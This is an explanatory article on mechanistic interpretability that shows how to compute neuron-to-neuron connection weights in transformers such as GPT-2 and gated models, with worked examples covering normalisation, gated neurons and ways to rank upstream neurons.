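# Neuron-to-neuron connection weights in transformers and what they explain

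## Neurons, the residual stream and the idea of a connection weight

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It contains many small computing units called neurons. A connection weight is a number that measures how strongly one neuron's activity raises or lowers a later neuron's activity. Anyone with the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) can calculate it without running the model on any text. Researchers hope that the connection weights leading into a neuron show which simpler neurons it draws on, and that those neurons explain what it does.

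This line of work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), transformers are suited to such study because they are modular and their layers combine results by addition. Connection weights of this kind would not exist without that addition.

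### The residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a 2019 model, each vector has 768 numbers. The token's vector is the starting value of a running sum called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. Each token position has its own residual stream, which stays the same length at every layer.

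A layer has two parts, attention heads and an MLP. An attention head compares the current token with itself and the tokens before it, and gives each of them a weight. It then copies information from the residual streams at those positions, in proportion to the weights, into the stream at the current position. The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) holds the neurons, and it works on each position separately. If *h* is the stream that enters a layer, the layer does this:

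*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The residual stream at any depth is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLPs. After the last layer, the model multiplies this sum by the unembedding matrix to get the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

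Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel. All layers communicate through it, and it does no processing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a neuron near the end of the model has access to the output of a neuron near the beginning, even with dozens of layers in between.

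### What a single neuron computes

A neuron in an MLP layer has two vectors of its own, each as long as the residual stream. The input weights determine what it responds to, and the output vector is what it contributes. For a stream *x*, input weights *r*, output vector *w* and a constant *b* (the bias), the steps are:

pre-activation = *r* · *x* + *b*

activation = *g*(pre-activation)

contribution to the stream = activation × *w*

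The dot in the first line stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. It is large when the stream points in roughly the direction of the input weights. The function *g* is the nonlinearity. The original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, while GPT-2 uses a similar but smoother function called GELU. Researchers say that a neuron "reads" from the stream when it computes the dot product and "writes" to the stream in the last line. The text changes how much of *w* the neuron adds, but not *w* itself.

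An MLP layer is a few thousand of these neurons in parallel, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues noticed that in some neurons the input weights and the output vector point in nearly opposite directions. Such a neuron detects something in the stream and adds the negative of it back, which may be how the model removes information it no longer needs.

Many newer models, including Llama 3, use gated neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes each gated neuron as having three vectors: a linear input vector, a gate vector and an output vector. An earlier neuron therefore has two connection weights to a later one, one through the gate and one through the linear input.

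The model normalises the stream before each neuron reads it, to keep its numbers at a manageable scale. This complicates analysis based on weights alone. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the entries, divides by a measure of their spread, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that every operation except the division is fixed and can be absorbed into the weights of whatever reads the stream next. The division depends on the text, but at any one token it scales every contribution to a given neuron by the same positive number, so the signs and relative sizes of those contributions don't change. It does make contributions to neurons in different layers harder to compare.

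### From two vectors to one number

Suppose an earlier neuron and a later neuron sit in different layers. The later neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the stream, and the stream is a sum. The dot product of a vector with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products. So the later neuron's pre-activation splits into parts, one for each thing that some earlier component added, and the part that comes from the earlier neuron is

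(earlier neuron's activation) × (its output vector · the later neuron's input weights).

The activation varies from text to text, while the second factor is fixed once training ends. This second factor, with the normalisation parameters folded in, is the connection weight. If it is positive, activity in the earlier neuron raises the later neuron's pre-activation, and if it is negative, activity lowers it. If it is near zero, the later neuron barely responds to what the earlier one adds. The earlier neuron of a pair is called the upstream neuron and the later one the downstream neuron.

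We compare neurons rather than individual entries of the residual stream because those entries have no meaning of their own. If we rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave identically with different numbers in every slot. The dot product between an output vector and a later neuron's input weights would also stay the same. Neurons cannot be mixed in this way, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately.

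A connection weight measures only the direct path from one neuron to another, which runs through the residual stream alone at a single token position. The upstream neuron may also affect the downstream one by an indirect path, for instance by changing what an attention head copies or by exciting a third neuron between them.

### Building a feature out of simpler ones

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not a single neuron carries it. "This token is a surname" and "this passage is in French" could both be features. Interpretability researchers expect later layers to build complicated features from simpler ones that earlier layers compute.

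Take someone who comes across the word "Apple" in a newspaper. Two cues tell this reader that it means the company: the word itself, and the fact that the article is about business. Now imagine a transformer with an upstream neuron for the word "apple", another for business text and a third for cooking. (An attention head would have to bring the business and cooking information over from earlier words.) Let each of them have an activation of 2 when it responds and 0 when it doesn't. A later neuron has connection weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.7 from the three, and a bias of −1.5. Leaving normalisation aside, its pre-activation looks like this:

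| What the text contains | Pre-activation |
|---|---|
| The word "apple" alone | 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 |
| Business text without the word | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| The word in business text | 1.2 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 0.7 |
| The word in a recipe | 1.2 − 1.4 − 1.5 = −1.7 |

With a ReLU, the later neuron outputs zero in every row except the third. Someone who knew only the three connection weights and what the upstream neurons respond to could guess that the later neuron represents Apple the company. The numbers are invented, and real neurons are seldom so tidy, but the method relies on this inference.

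A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as a surname and a piece of computer code. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that changing the neuron's activation affect the model's behaviour for each feature. If an upstream neuron is polysemantic, we cannot tell from a large connection weight which of its features the downstream neuron uses.

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about a hundred to one, so space is scarce. Still, superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were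 enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Overlap also affects connection weights, because two vectors that share a crowded space can have a sizeable dot product by chance. Researchers call the resulting useless or harmful weights interference weights.

One response is to analyze learned features instead of neurons. These are the units of a second, wider network trained to re-express what the model computes, under a penalty that keeps most of them at zero on any given token. Many are easier to interpret than neurons. A transcoder is one such network, trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Each of its units has a vector for reading the stream and a vector for writing to it, just like a neuron, so the same dot product gives a weight between two learned features, or between a learned feature and a logit. All such products are called virtual weights, and a connection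 weight is a virtual weight between two neurons.

### Explaining a neuron from the texts that activate it

The more familiar way to explain a neuron is to run the model over a large body of text and look for what the passages that most activate the neuron have in common. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 a neuron's activations token by token and asked for a short explanation. They then had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone, and scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

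OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. A little over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or higher, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Its comments on the limits of even high-scoring explanations are more relevant here. The explanations describe a correlation between text and activation but not the mechanism behind it, so they may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. They also don't describe the neuron's effect on later computation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might help the model capitalize the next word or might help it count sentences.

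A neuron's connection weights from upstream neurons are part of the mechanism that activates it, and its weights to downstream neurons are part of its effect. These weights are the same for every text, whereas a collection of the passages that activate the neuron most strongly depends on which texts the researcher used.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) argues for using weights alongside activations, with learned features in place of neurons. It compares the connections that stand out in the weights with those that were active on one short prompt, "The team completed all". Two strong upstream connections appeared in both analyses, while other connections on the prompt depended on the particular words before "all". This is mild support for the idea that the strongest weights generalise across contexts, because it comes from a single prompt. Another feature in the same example is more instructive,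 because a very strong weight from an earlier feature accounted for its behaviour. The tokens with the strongest direct weights to it, which included "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", had nothing to do with that behaviour.

Connection weights are also hard to interpret on their own. A weight of 0.6 from neuron 2,114 in layer 5 means nothing until someone knows what that neuron responds to, and the quickest way to find out is usually to look at the texts that activate it. Explanations based on weights therefore tend to rely on labels that come from activating texts, even though they are meant to improve on that method.

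### Where the idea came from

Researchers first read weights between hidden neurons this way in image-recognition networks, in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that began in the online journal Distill in 2020. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) set out the method in *Visualizing Weights*. They compared a trained network to a compiled computer program, where the weights are the machine instructions and understanding them starts with naming the variables. For a weight between two neurons, that means finding out what each neuron represents. As far as Voss and colleagues knew, nobody outside their project had mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

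In those networks, the weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers is a parameter that one can look up. A transformer has no parameter that links one MLP neuron to another, since everything passes through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer gives a set of virtual weights, which connect the two layers as if nothing lay between them.

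"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" made little use of this idea for neurons. It studied small models of at most two layers, with attention heads but no MLPs. It called the omission a major weakness because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An appendix sketched a way to analyze one MLP layer's effect on another. Elhage and colleagues thought this approach workable in principle, but they had found few neurons they could interpret.

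Bills and colleagues applied the product to neurons across a whole model. Along with the written explanations, they released lists of the upstream and downstream neurons with the most positive and most negative connection weights for individual neurons of GPT-2 XL. The project's README, copied on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, gives the definition they used. It also reports that in August 2023 the team found they had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly wrong version of GELU, which made the published activations a little inaccurate. This error does not affect the neuron-to-neuron lists, because they do not depend on activations.

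The calculation now takes little time. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) scored every possible connection between the components of seven models, including neuron pairs, using a version of the product that corrects for the lengths of the vectors. GPT-2 small has about 630 million neuron pairs, and its whole map took 15 seconds to compute on one consumer graphics card. Pythia-6.9B, with 130 billion pairs, took 11 minutes. Wang cautions that the map shows the connections that the weights permit, some of which may carry little signal on real text.

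To explain a particular neuron, an investigator first computes its connection weights from all earlier neurons. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL has about 300,000 of these weights. The investigator then ranks them, decides how far down the list to go, and works out what the highest-ranked neurons respond to and what they would jointly make the later neuron detect. This explanation is provisional, because attention heads and intermediate neurons may contribute as much as the direct path does, and some of the large weights may be interference. The investigator must therefore test it by changing the upstream activations in the running model and checking whether the later neuron changes as predicted.

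## Computing the connection weight between two neurons

To compute a connection weight exactly, we need to include normalisation in the dot product of the two vectors. This takes a little algebra, and gated neurons complicate it further.

### The pre-activation as a sum

Take the stream *x* at one token position, just before an MLP layer reads it. Each earlier component added a fixed vector *u*, multiplied by a number *c* that depends on the text:

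*x* = *c*₁*u*₁ + *c*₂*u*₂ + *c*₃*u*₃ + …

For an upstream neuron, *u* is the output vector (the *w* of the earlier formulas) and *c* is the activation. The sum also includes the token's starting vector and the constant bias vectors that layers add, all with *c* equal to 1, as well as the outputs of attention layers. This section follows the derivation in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026), which splits each attention layer's output into as many fixed vectors as the stream has dimensions, each scaled by a number that varies with the text.

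The model then normalises the stream. In GPT-2 this step is

LN(*x*) = γ ⊙ (*x* − *m*) / *Z* + β

where *m* is the average of the entries of *x* and *Z* is their standard deviation (with a tiny constant added under the square root so that the model never divides by zero). The gain γ and the shift β are learned vectors with one entry per dimension, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A downstream neuron with input weights *r* and bias *b* computes

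pre-activation = *r* · LN(*x*) + *b*

We can fold the gain γ into the input weights *r*, because multiplying each entry of the stream by γ and then by *r* is the same as multiplying it by their product. This gives effective input weights *v* = γ ⊙ *r*. The shift β contributes *r* · β, which is the same on every text, so we can add it to the bias to get *b*′ = *b* + *r* · β. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) both fold in the two parameters this way before calculating anything from neurons' weights.

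Centring, the subtraction of *m*, can move to the output vectors. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so subtracting the stream's average gives the same result as subtracting from each *u* the average of its own entries. Call the centred output vector *ũ*. The pre-activation is now

[*c*₁(*ũ*₁ · *v*) + *c*₂(*ũ*₂ · *v*) + …] / *Z* + *b*′

and a single upstream neuron contributes *c*(*ũ* · *v*)/*Z*. The connection weight is *ũ* · *v*.

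The dot product is the same whether we centre the output vector, the effective input weights or both. Centring subtracts a vector's average from each of its entries, and the part this removes adds nothing to the dot product if the other vector is centred. Layer normalisation subtracts the average before it applies the gain, so if we centre the input weights, we have to absorb the gain first and centre *v*, not *r*. Wang centres both sides so that the stored output vectors contain only what some later component could receive.

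Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use RMSNorm, a simpler step that skips the centring and divides the entries by their root mean square. Knittel and Pfister note that the derivation still holds with a different *Z*. The connection weight is then just *u* · *v*.

### A worked example

Suppose the stream has only four dimensions. The first, third and fourth rows of this table are given, and the second and fifth are calculated from them.

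| | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector *u* | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Centred output vector *ũ* | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gain γ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Input weights *r* | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Effective input weights *v* | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The entries of *u* average 0.2, so centring takes 0.2 off each. Without centring, the dot product is

*u* · *v* = 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.2

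and with centring it is

*ũ* · *v* = 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.0

The second number is the connection weight. If the upstream neuron has an activation of 3 at a token where *Z* is 2, it adds 3 × 1.0 / 2 = 1.5 to the downstream neuron's pre-activation. At another token with the same activation but a *Z* of 4, it adds 0.75.

The two dot products differ by the average entry of *u* times the sum of the entries of *v*, which here is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Centring therefore doesn't change the dot product if either factor is zero.

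Anyone who repeats this calculation on a real model needs to know how their software has already changed the weights, if at all. TransformerLens, a library that many interpretability researchers use, long absorbed the normalisation parameters and centred the weights by default when it loaded a model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that version 3.0.0, released in April 2026, introduced a loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old processing, and that version 4.0.0 removed the old loader in September. For our example, a script that multiplies the stored output vector by the stored input weights would have returned 1.0 under the old default but would return *u* · *r*, which is 1.5, under the new one, with no warning of the change.

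### OpenAI's definition for GPT-2

OpenAI's lists of related neurons in GPT-2 XL, which Bills and colleagues released in 2023, rest on a slightly simpler formula. The project's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability* reproduces, defines the connection strength between neuron *n*₁ in one layer and neuron *n*₂ in a later layer as a product of three pieces of the GPT-2 code. With the indexing tidied up, it is

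c_proj[*n*₁, :] · diag(ln_2.g) · c_fc[:, *n*₂]

Row *n*₁ of c_proj, from the earlier layer, is the upstream neuron's output vector. Column *n*₂ of c_fc, from the later layer, holds the downstream neuron's input weights. The term between them, ln_2.g, is the gain of the normalisation step before the later layer's MLP, written as a diagonal matrix so that it multiplies entry by entry. The whole product is *u* · *v* in the notation above. It includes the gain but not the centring or the division by *Z*, so it gives 1.2 for our example.

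Leaving out the centring makes each weight wrong by the amount in the formula above. For a fixed downstream neuron, the sum of the entries of *v* is the same for every upstream neuron, so the error varies only with the average entry of the upstream neuron's output vector. Upstream neurons whose output entries average well above or below zero therefore move up or down the list. The error may well be small for most pairs, since an output vector in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries of both signs, but removing it takes almost no computation, and even a small reordering would be noticeable in a short list of the strongest connections.

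Leaving out *Z* doesn't change the order of the upstream lists, since all the connections into one neuron have the same *Z*. The downstream lists include neurons from several layers, each with its own *Z*, so it is safer to compare them one layer at a time.

The README uses the same method to compute the weight from a token to a neuron, replacing the output vector with the token's starting vector.

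### The denominator

*Z* cannot also be absorbed into the weights, because it depends on the whole stream at each token. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that, in GPT-2, *Z* is consistently higher at the first position of a text and at the marker that separates documents. The same upstream activation therefore contributes less at those positions. An investigator who runs the model can record *Z*, which is one number per token for each normalisation step, and the contributions then add up exactly to the pre-activation.

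Even then, removing the upstream neuron's output wouldn't necessarily lower the pre-activation by its contribution of 1.5, because this also changes *Z*, which rescales the rest of the stream. In our example, the neuron adds (1.2, −1.2, −0.6, 0.6) to the centred stream. If the rest of the stream is at right angles to this vector and contributes 0.5 to the pre-activation, removing the neuron's output lowers *Z* from 2 to about 1.76 and raises that contribution to 0.57. The pre-activation (bias aside) then drops from 2.0 to 0.57, a change of 1.43 instead of 1.5.

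One neuron among hundreds of thousands would normally change *Z* far less than this, but the discrepancy can be serious for larger components. Baroni and colleagues measured how much each attention head in GPT-2 small directly affects the logit of the correct next token, both with the final *Z* held fixed and with *Z* recalculated after removing the head's output. The two measurements differed by 49% of the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. This result is for whole heads and the final logits, so it is weak evidence about the size of the error for a pair of neurons. It is still a good reason to be careful about treating the summed contributions of a large group of neurons as the effect of removing them.

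Baroni and colleagues solved this by replacing the varying denominator *Z* with a fixed average. They did this one normalisation step at a time, training the model a little further after each replacement, because replacing them all at once damaged the model irreparably. The method worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large collection of text, the altered GPT-2 XL had a prediction loss of 2.40, against 2.37 for the original. On the unfiltered collection, the altered model's average loss was enormous, which they attributed to extreme overconfidence on a handful of sequences. Because *Z* is constant in these models, it can be absorbed into the connection weight, which makes weights into different layers comparable.

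The altered models differ from the originals, though, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using one to study the other. There is some evidence that the original GPT-2 uses the denominator. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) argues that the variance in GPT-2's layer normalisation works in effect like an if-then condition on token positions. Baroni and colleagues also looked at GPT-2's "confidence neurons", which earlier researchers had proposed regulate the model's confidence through layer normalisation, and found them inactive once the varying denominator was removed. They conclude that layer normalisation cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. Their experiment supports the claim that a GPT-2 model can learn to do without it, but doesn't rule out that the original model uses it. Connection weights would not capture the influence of a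 neuron that acts mainly by changing *Z*.

Some models add a second denominator. Gemma 2, for example, normalises an MLP layer's output before adding it to the stream, as well as normalising what the layer reads. The gain of this extra step can be absorbed into the output vector, just as the other gain goes into the input weights. If *u*′ is the output vector with that gain included, an upstream neuron's contribution becomes

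*c*(*u*′ · *v*) / (*Z*ₒᵤₜ × *Z*)

where *Z*ₒᵤₜ is the root mean square of the upstream layer's whole output at that token. Neurons in the same upstream layer share it, but neurons in different upstream layers do not. In such a model, even the list of upstream neurons for one downstream neuron mixes different scales, and a ranking by connection weight alone is reliable only within a single upstream layer.

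### Raw product or cosine

The dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as the angle between them. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle, which runs from −1 to 1. In the example, *ũ* has a length of about 0.63 and *v* a length of about 1.73, so the cosine is 1.0 / (0.63 × 1.73), or 0.91. Centring *v* as well leaves the dot product at 1.0 but shortens *v*, which raises the cosine to 0.95. The second figure follows Wang's convention and is better for comparison with other work, because it ignores a part of *v* that can never affect the neuron.

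The raw product is the right choice for finding what drives a particular downstream neuron, because a longer output vector has a larger effect at the same activation. Suppose another upstream neuron had an output vector that pointed in the same direction as the one in our example but was a tenth as long. Its cosine would also be 0.91, but its connection weight would be 0.1, so it would need an activation of 30 to make the same contribution.

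The cosine is more useful for comparing pairs across layers or models whose vectors differ in length, and for judging whether two vectors align better than they would by chance. As a benchmark for chance alignment, Wang reports that the cosine of two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.036. The largest absolute value among all neuron pairs in the trained model is 0.89. Our example exceeds that maximum, but only because its vectors have four dimensions, where close alignment by chance is common. Wang's map uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it omits the sign needed to tell whether a connection raises or lowers the downstream pre-activation.

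Neither number reflects how active the upstream neuron usually is. A large weight from a neuron that rarely activates may matter less than a modest weight from a neuron whose activation varies constantly, so Knittel and Pfister combine the weight with the variance of the activation when they rank neurons.

### Gated neurons

For a gated neuron, the dot product of the stream with the gate vector gives a number *p*, and the dot product with the linear input vector gives a number *q*. In SwiGLU, the version in Llama and OLMo, the activation is

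Swish(*p*) × *q*

Swish is similar to ReLU but smooth. It is close to *p* when *p* is large and positive and close to zero when *p* is very negative, but it dips slightly below zero in between. Gemma uses GeGLU, which differs only in using GELU instead of Swish.

Of an upstream neuron's two connection weights, let *G* be the gate weight and *L* the linear weight. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* finds that in many neurons the two reading vectors are roughly at right angles, so one weight may tell us very little about the other. If the upstream activation rises by a small amount δ, and *Z* stays the same, the downstream activation changes by about

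(δ / *Z*) × [*G* × Swish′(*p*) × *q* + *L* × Swish(*p*)]

where Swish′ is the slope of Swish, which is positive unless *p* is below about −1.3. The gate weight comes multiplied by *q*, and the linear weight by Swish(*p*). Both of these depend on the text and can be negative, so neither weight's sign is enough to show whether the upstream neuron excites the downstream one.

The table below shows how the downstream activation changes when an upstream neuron adds 1 to either *p* or *q*, from each of four starting states.

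| Starting *p* | Starting *q* | Activation | After adding 1 to *p* | After adding 1 to *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | 2.86 | 3.52 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.76 | −2.86 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.27 | 0 | −0.54 |
| −6 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

In the first row, both positive weights raise the activation. In the second, the positive gate weight makes a negative activation more negative. In the third, where the gate is slightly below zero, the positive linear weight lowers the activation. In the last row, the gate is shut, so neither weight has much effect. Roughly, the gate weight affects whether the neuron responds strongly, and the linear weight affects the sign and size of the response once the gate is open.

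The second row also shows that a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation, which makes it subtract its output vector from the stream. If this neuron is upstream, a positive connection weight lowers the later neuron's pre-activation at those tokens. GPT-2's neurons can also have negative activations, but GELU never falls below about −0.17, so an upstream neuron's effect opposite to the sign of the connection weight is at most small.

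*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* points out a symmetry that makes signs even harder to interpret. Flipping the signs of both a gated neuron's linear input vector and its output vector leaves its behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. But the flip changes the sign of every linear weight into the neuron and every weight out of it, and training could have settled on either version. We therefore can't interpret a positive weight out of a gated neuron until we know what the neuron responds to when its activation is positive and when it is negative.

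The same argument applies to size. If we double a neuron's linear input vector and halve its output vector, its activation doubles and its effect on the stream stays the same, but the weights out of it are half as large. In gated models, the raw connection weights of two upstream neurons therefore aren't strictly comparable until we multiply them by typical activations. The cosine avoids this problem but still doesn't measure how much the neuron contributes.

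Researchers who want a single list of upstream neurons have tended to favour the gate. In their layer-by-layer analysis of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Knittel and Pfister treat the gate as the downstream neuron's activation because it is the main source of nonlinearity. For upstream neurons, they use the full product of gate and linear branch as *c* because it scales the output vector. When they later intervene on the whole model, they also select inputs to the linear branch. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) breaks neurons' weight vectors into parts and describes each part in words. It treats both the gate and the linear input vector as reading from the stream, but uses only the gate vector for the input side of its experiments. Using only the gate is a sensible shortcut for finding out when a neuron responds, but it leaves out whatever determines the sign of the response,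 so an explanation of a gated neuron should report both weights.

### Every pair in a model

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each. It has 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and each pair of layers has 6,400 × 6,400 pairs of neurons, so the model has about 46 billion connection weights. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers of 4,864 neurons, which gives about 6.5 billion pairs of neurons. Its neurons are gated, so each pair has two weights, for a total of about 13 billion.

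Storing all the neuron-to-neuron connection weights in GPT-2 XL at four bytes each would take about 185 gigabytes, but this is seldom necessary because the weights into a neuron can be computed when needed. For a neuron in the last layer, this means taking the dot product of its effective input weights with each of 300,800 output vectors. An ordinary computer can easily do the roughly half a billion multiplications required. Knittel and Pfister observe that most of the dot products are close to zero, so a short list of the largest ones for each neuron may keep most of what is useful.

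The 46 billion connection weights are far from independent. The neurons' input weights and output vectors in GPT-2 XL contain just under a billion parameters, about one for every 47 connection weights. Any two layers have 41 million connections between them, all of which pass through a stream with 1,600 dimensions. Training therefore can't adjust one connection weight without changing others. Any change to a neuron's output vector alters its weights to thousands of later neurons, including many for which its output may not be useful.

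## Ranking the upstream neurons that matter

A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL has about 300,000 connection weights from earlier neurons, so explaining it requires a much shorter list. The neurons with the largest weights are not necessarily the ones that matter most, because a connection weight gives only the change in the downstream pre-activation per unit of upstream activation, and some upstream neurons' activations hardly change from one token to the next.

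### Weight and variation

An upstream neuron with connection weight *k* and normalised activation *a* (its activation divided by *Z*) contributes *ka* to the downstream neuron's pre-activation. Suppose neuron A has a weight of 2.0, and its normalised activation averages 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. It adds about 6 to the pre-activation at every token, give or take 0.2. This nearly constant contribution works like a bias, so it can't explain why the downstream neuron responds to some texts and not others. Neuron B has a weight of only 0.5, but its normalised activation has a standard deviation of 1.0, so its contribution typically varies by 0.5.

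Multiplying a quantity by *k* multiplies its variance (the square of the standard deviation) by *k*², which gives

variance of the contribution = *k*² × Var(*a*)

The variance of A's contribution is 2.0² × 0.1² = 0.04, and the variance of B's is 0.5² × 1.0² = 0.25. B's contribution has about six times the variance of A's, even though B's weight is a quarter of A's.

The same product comes up in pruning, where engineers delete parts of a trained network to make it smaller. In *STADE*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Alyoussef and colleagues (2025) worked out the error from deleting one input to a neuron. If the neuron's bias can change to compensate, the best fix is to add the input's average contribution to the bias, which leaves an expected squared error of *k*² × Var(*a*). If the bias can't change, the error also includes the square of that average contribution. For neuron A, the error would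 be 36.04 instead of 0.04. The network needs A's average contribution, but we learn little about the downstream neuron from it.

Pruning experiments give some support to using the variance. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues deleted weights from the matrices in Llama-7B that read the MLP neurons' activations, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With half the weights deleted, ranking by weight times standard deviation gave a perplexity of 5.97, and a ranking that used the activations' overall size gave 5.99. With 90% deleted, the perplexities were 37.10 and 44.37, so the choice of ranking made little difference until most of the weights were deleted.

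An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, had already used activation variance times squared weight size to choose which inputs to remove. With half of LLaMA-7B pruned, the model had a perplexity of 31.80, compared with 366.43 for a method based on overall size. But their method also corrected the biases and pruned some layers more than others, so the difference can't be attributed to the variance alone.

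### Four rankings compared

Let's add a third upstream neuron, C, with a small weight and an activation that varies a lot. We also need the cosine between each neuron's output vector and the downstream neuron's input weights. The numbers are invented.

| Upstream neuron | Connection weight | Cosine | Standard deviation of normalised activation | Weight² × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
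| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.09 |

The upstream neurons rank A, B, C by raw weight. They rank B, A, C by cosine, because A's large weight comes from its long output vector. They rank C, B, A by variance and B, C, A by the product.

OpenAI's lists for GPT-2 XL rank neurons by raw weight. This ranking can be computed without running the model on text, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. *Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning* (2020) makes this point about linear models. If an input is scaled up, its weight shrinks to compensate, so the input looks less important even though its contribution is the same. Multiplying *k* by the standard deviation of *a* avoids this problem, because if we rescale an upstream gated neuron's vectors without altering its behaviour, the changes in the two factors cancel. Squaring the product removes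 the sign of *k*, which has to be recorded separately because an explanation needs it.

The cosine also avoids the problem of scale, but it ignores the length of the output vector. Some evidence from attention heads suggests that this affects the top of a ranking most. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compared two measures of how strongly one head in GPT-2 small feeds another, one sensitive to the size of the weights and one based only on angles. Their rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89 over all pairs of heads, but between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. Part of this drop is an artefact, because selecting pairs that are extreme on at least one measure weakens any correlation. Even so, an investigator who reads only the top of the list could get quite different neurons depending on which kind of measure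 they used.

Ranking upstream neurons by variance alone gives every neuron in a downstream layer the same list, so it can't show what drives a particular neuron. The ranking is still fine for deciding which neurons to delete from a model, which is how *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) uses it.

Both variance and the product require running the model on text, because weights are a poor guide to how a neuron's activation is distributed. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a gated neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose gate vector and linear input vector are very similar. They expected the two vectors' dot products with the input to usually have the same sign, which would make the activation positive. On about 20 million tokens, the gate was positive and the linear input negative 67.7% of the time, so the activation was usually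 negative.

The product can also understate the importance of neurons that rarely fire. A neuron with a standard deviation of 0.1 could always stay close to its average, like A, or it could be silent except on one token in 10,000, where its normalised activation is 10. With a weight of 2.0, both neurons score 0.04, but the second would add 20 to the pre-activation at those tokens and might be the main reason the downstream neuron ever becomes active. Many interesting neurons respond to something rare, so it makes sense to look at the largest raw weights as well, or to calculate the variance on texts that activate the downstream neuron.

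The product also scores each upstream neuron separately. If two of them always have the same activation, with a standard deviation of 1, and their weights are 1 and −1, each scores 1 even though their contributions cancel. Other rankings use how often two neurons are active together, or a connection's effect on the model's output.

### What chance alone would produce

Among 300,000 upstream neurons, some will align with any given vector by luck. We can estimate how closely from the cosine between two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other. That vector's squared coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/*d*. The cosine has a mean of zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√*d*, which is 1/40, or 0.025, in GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions.

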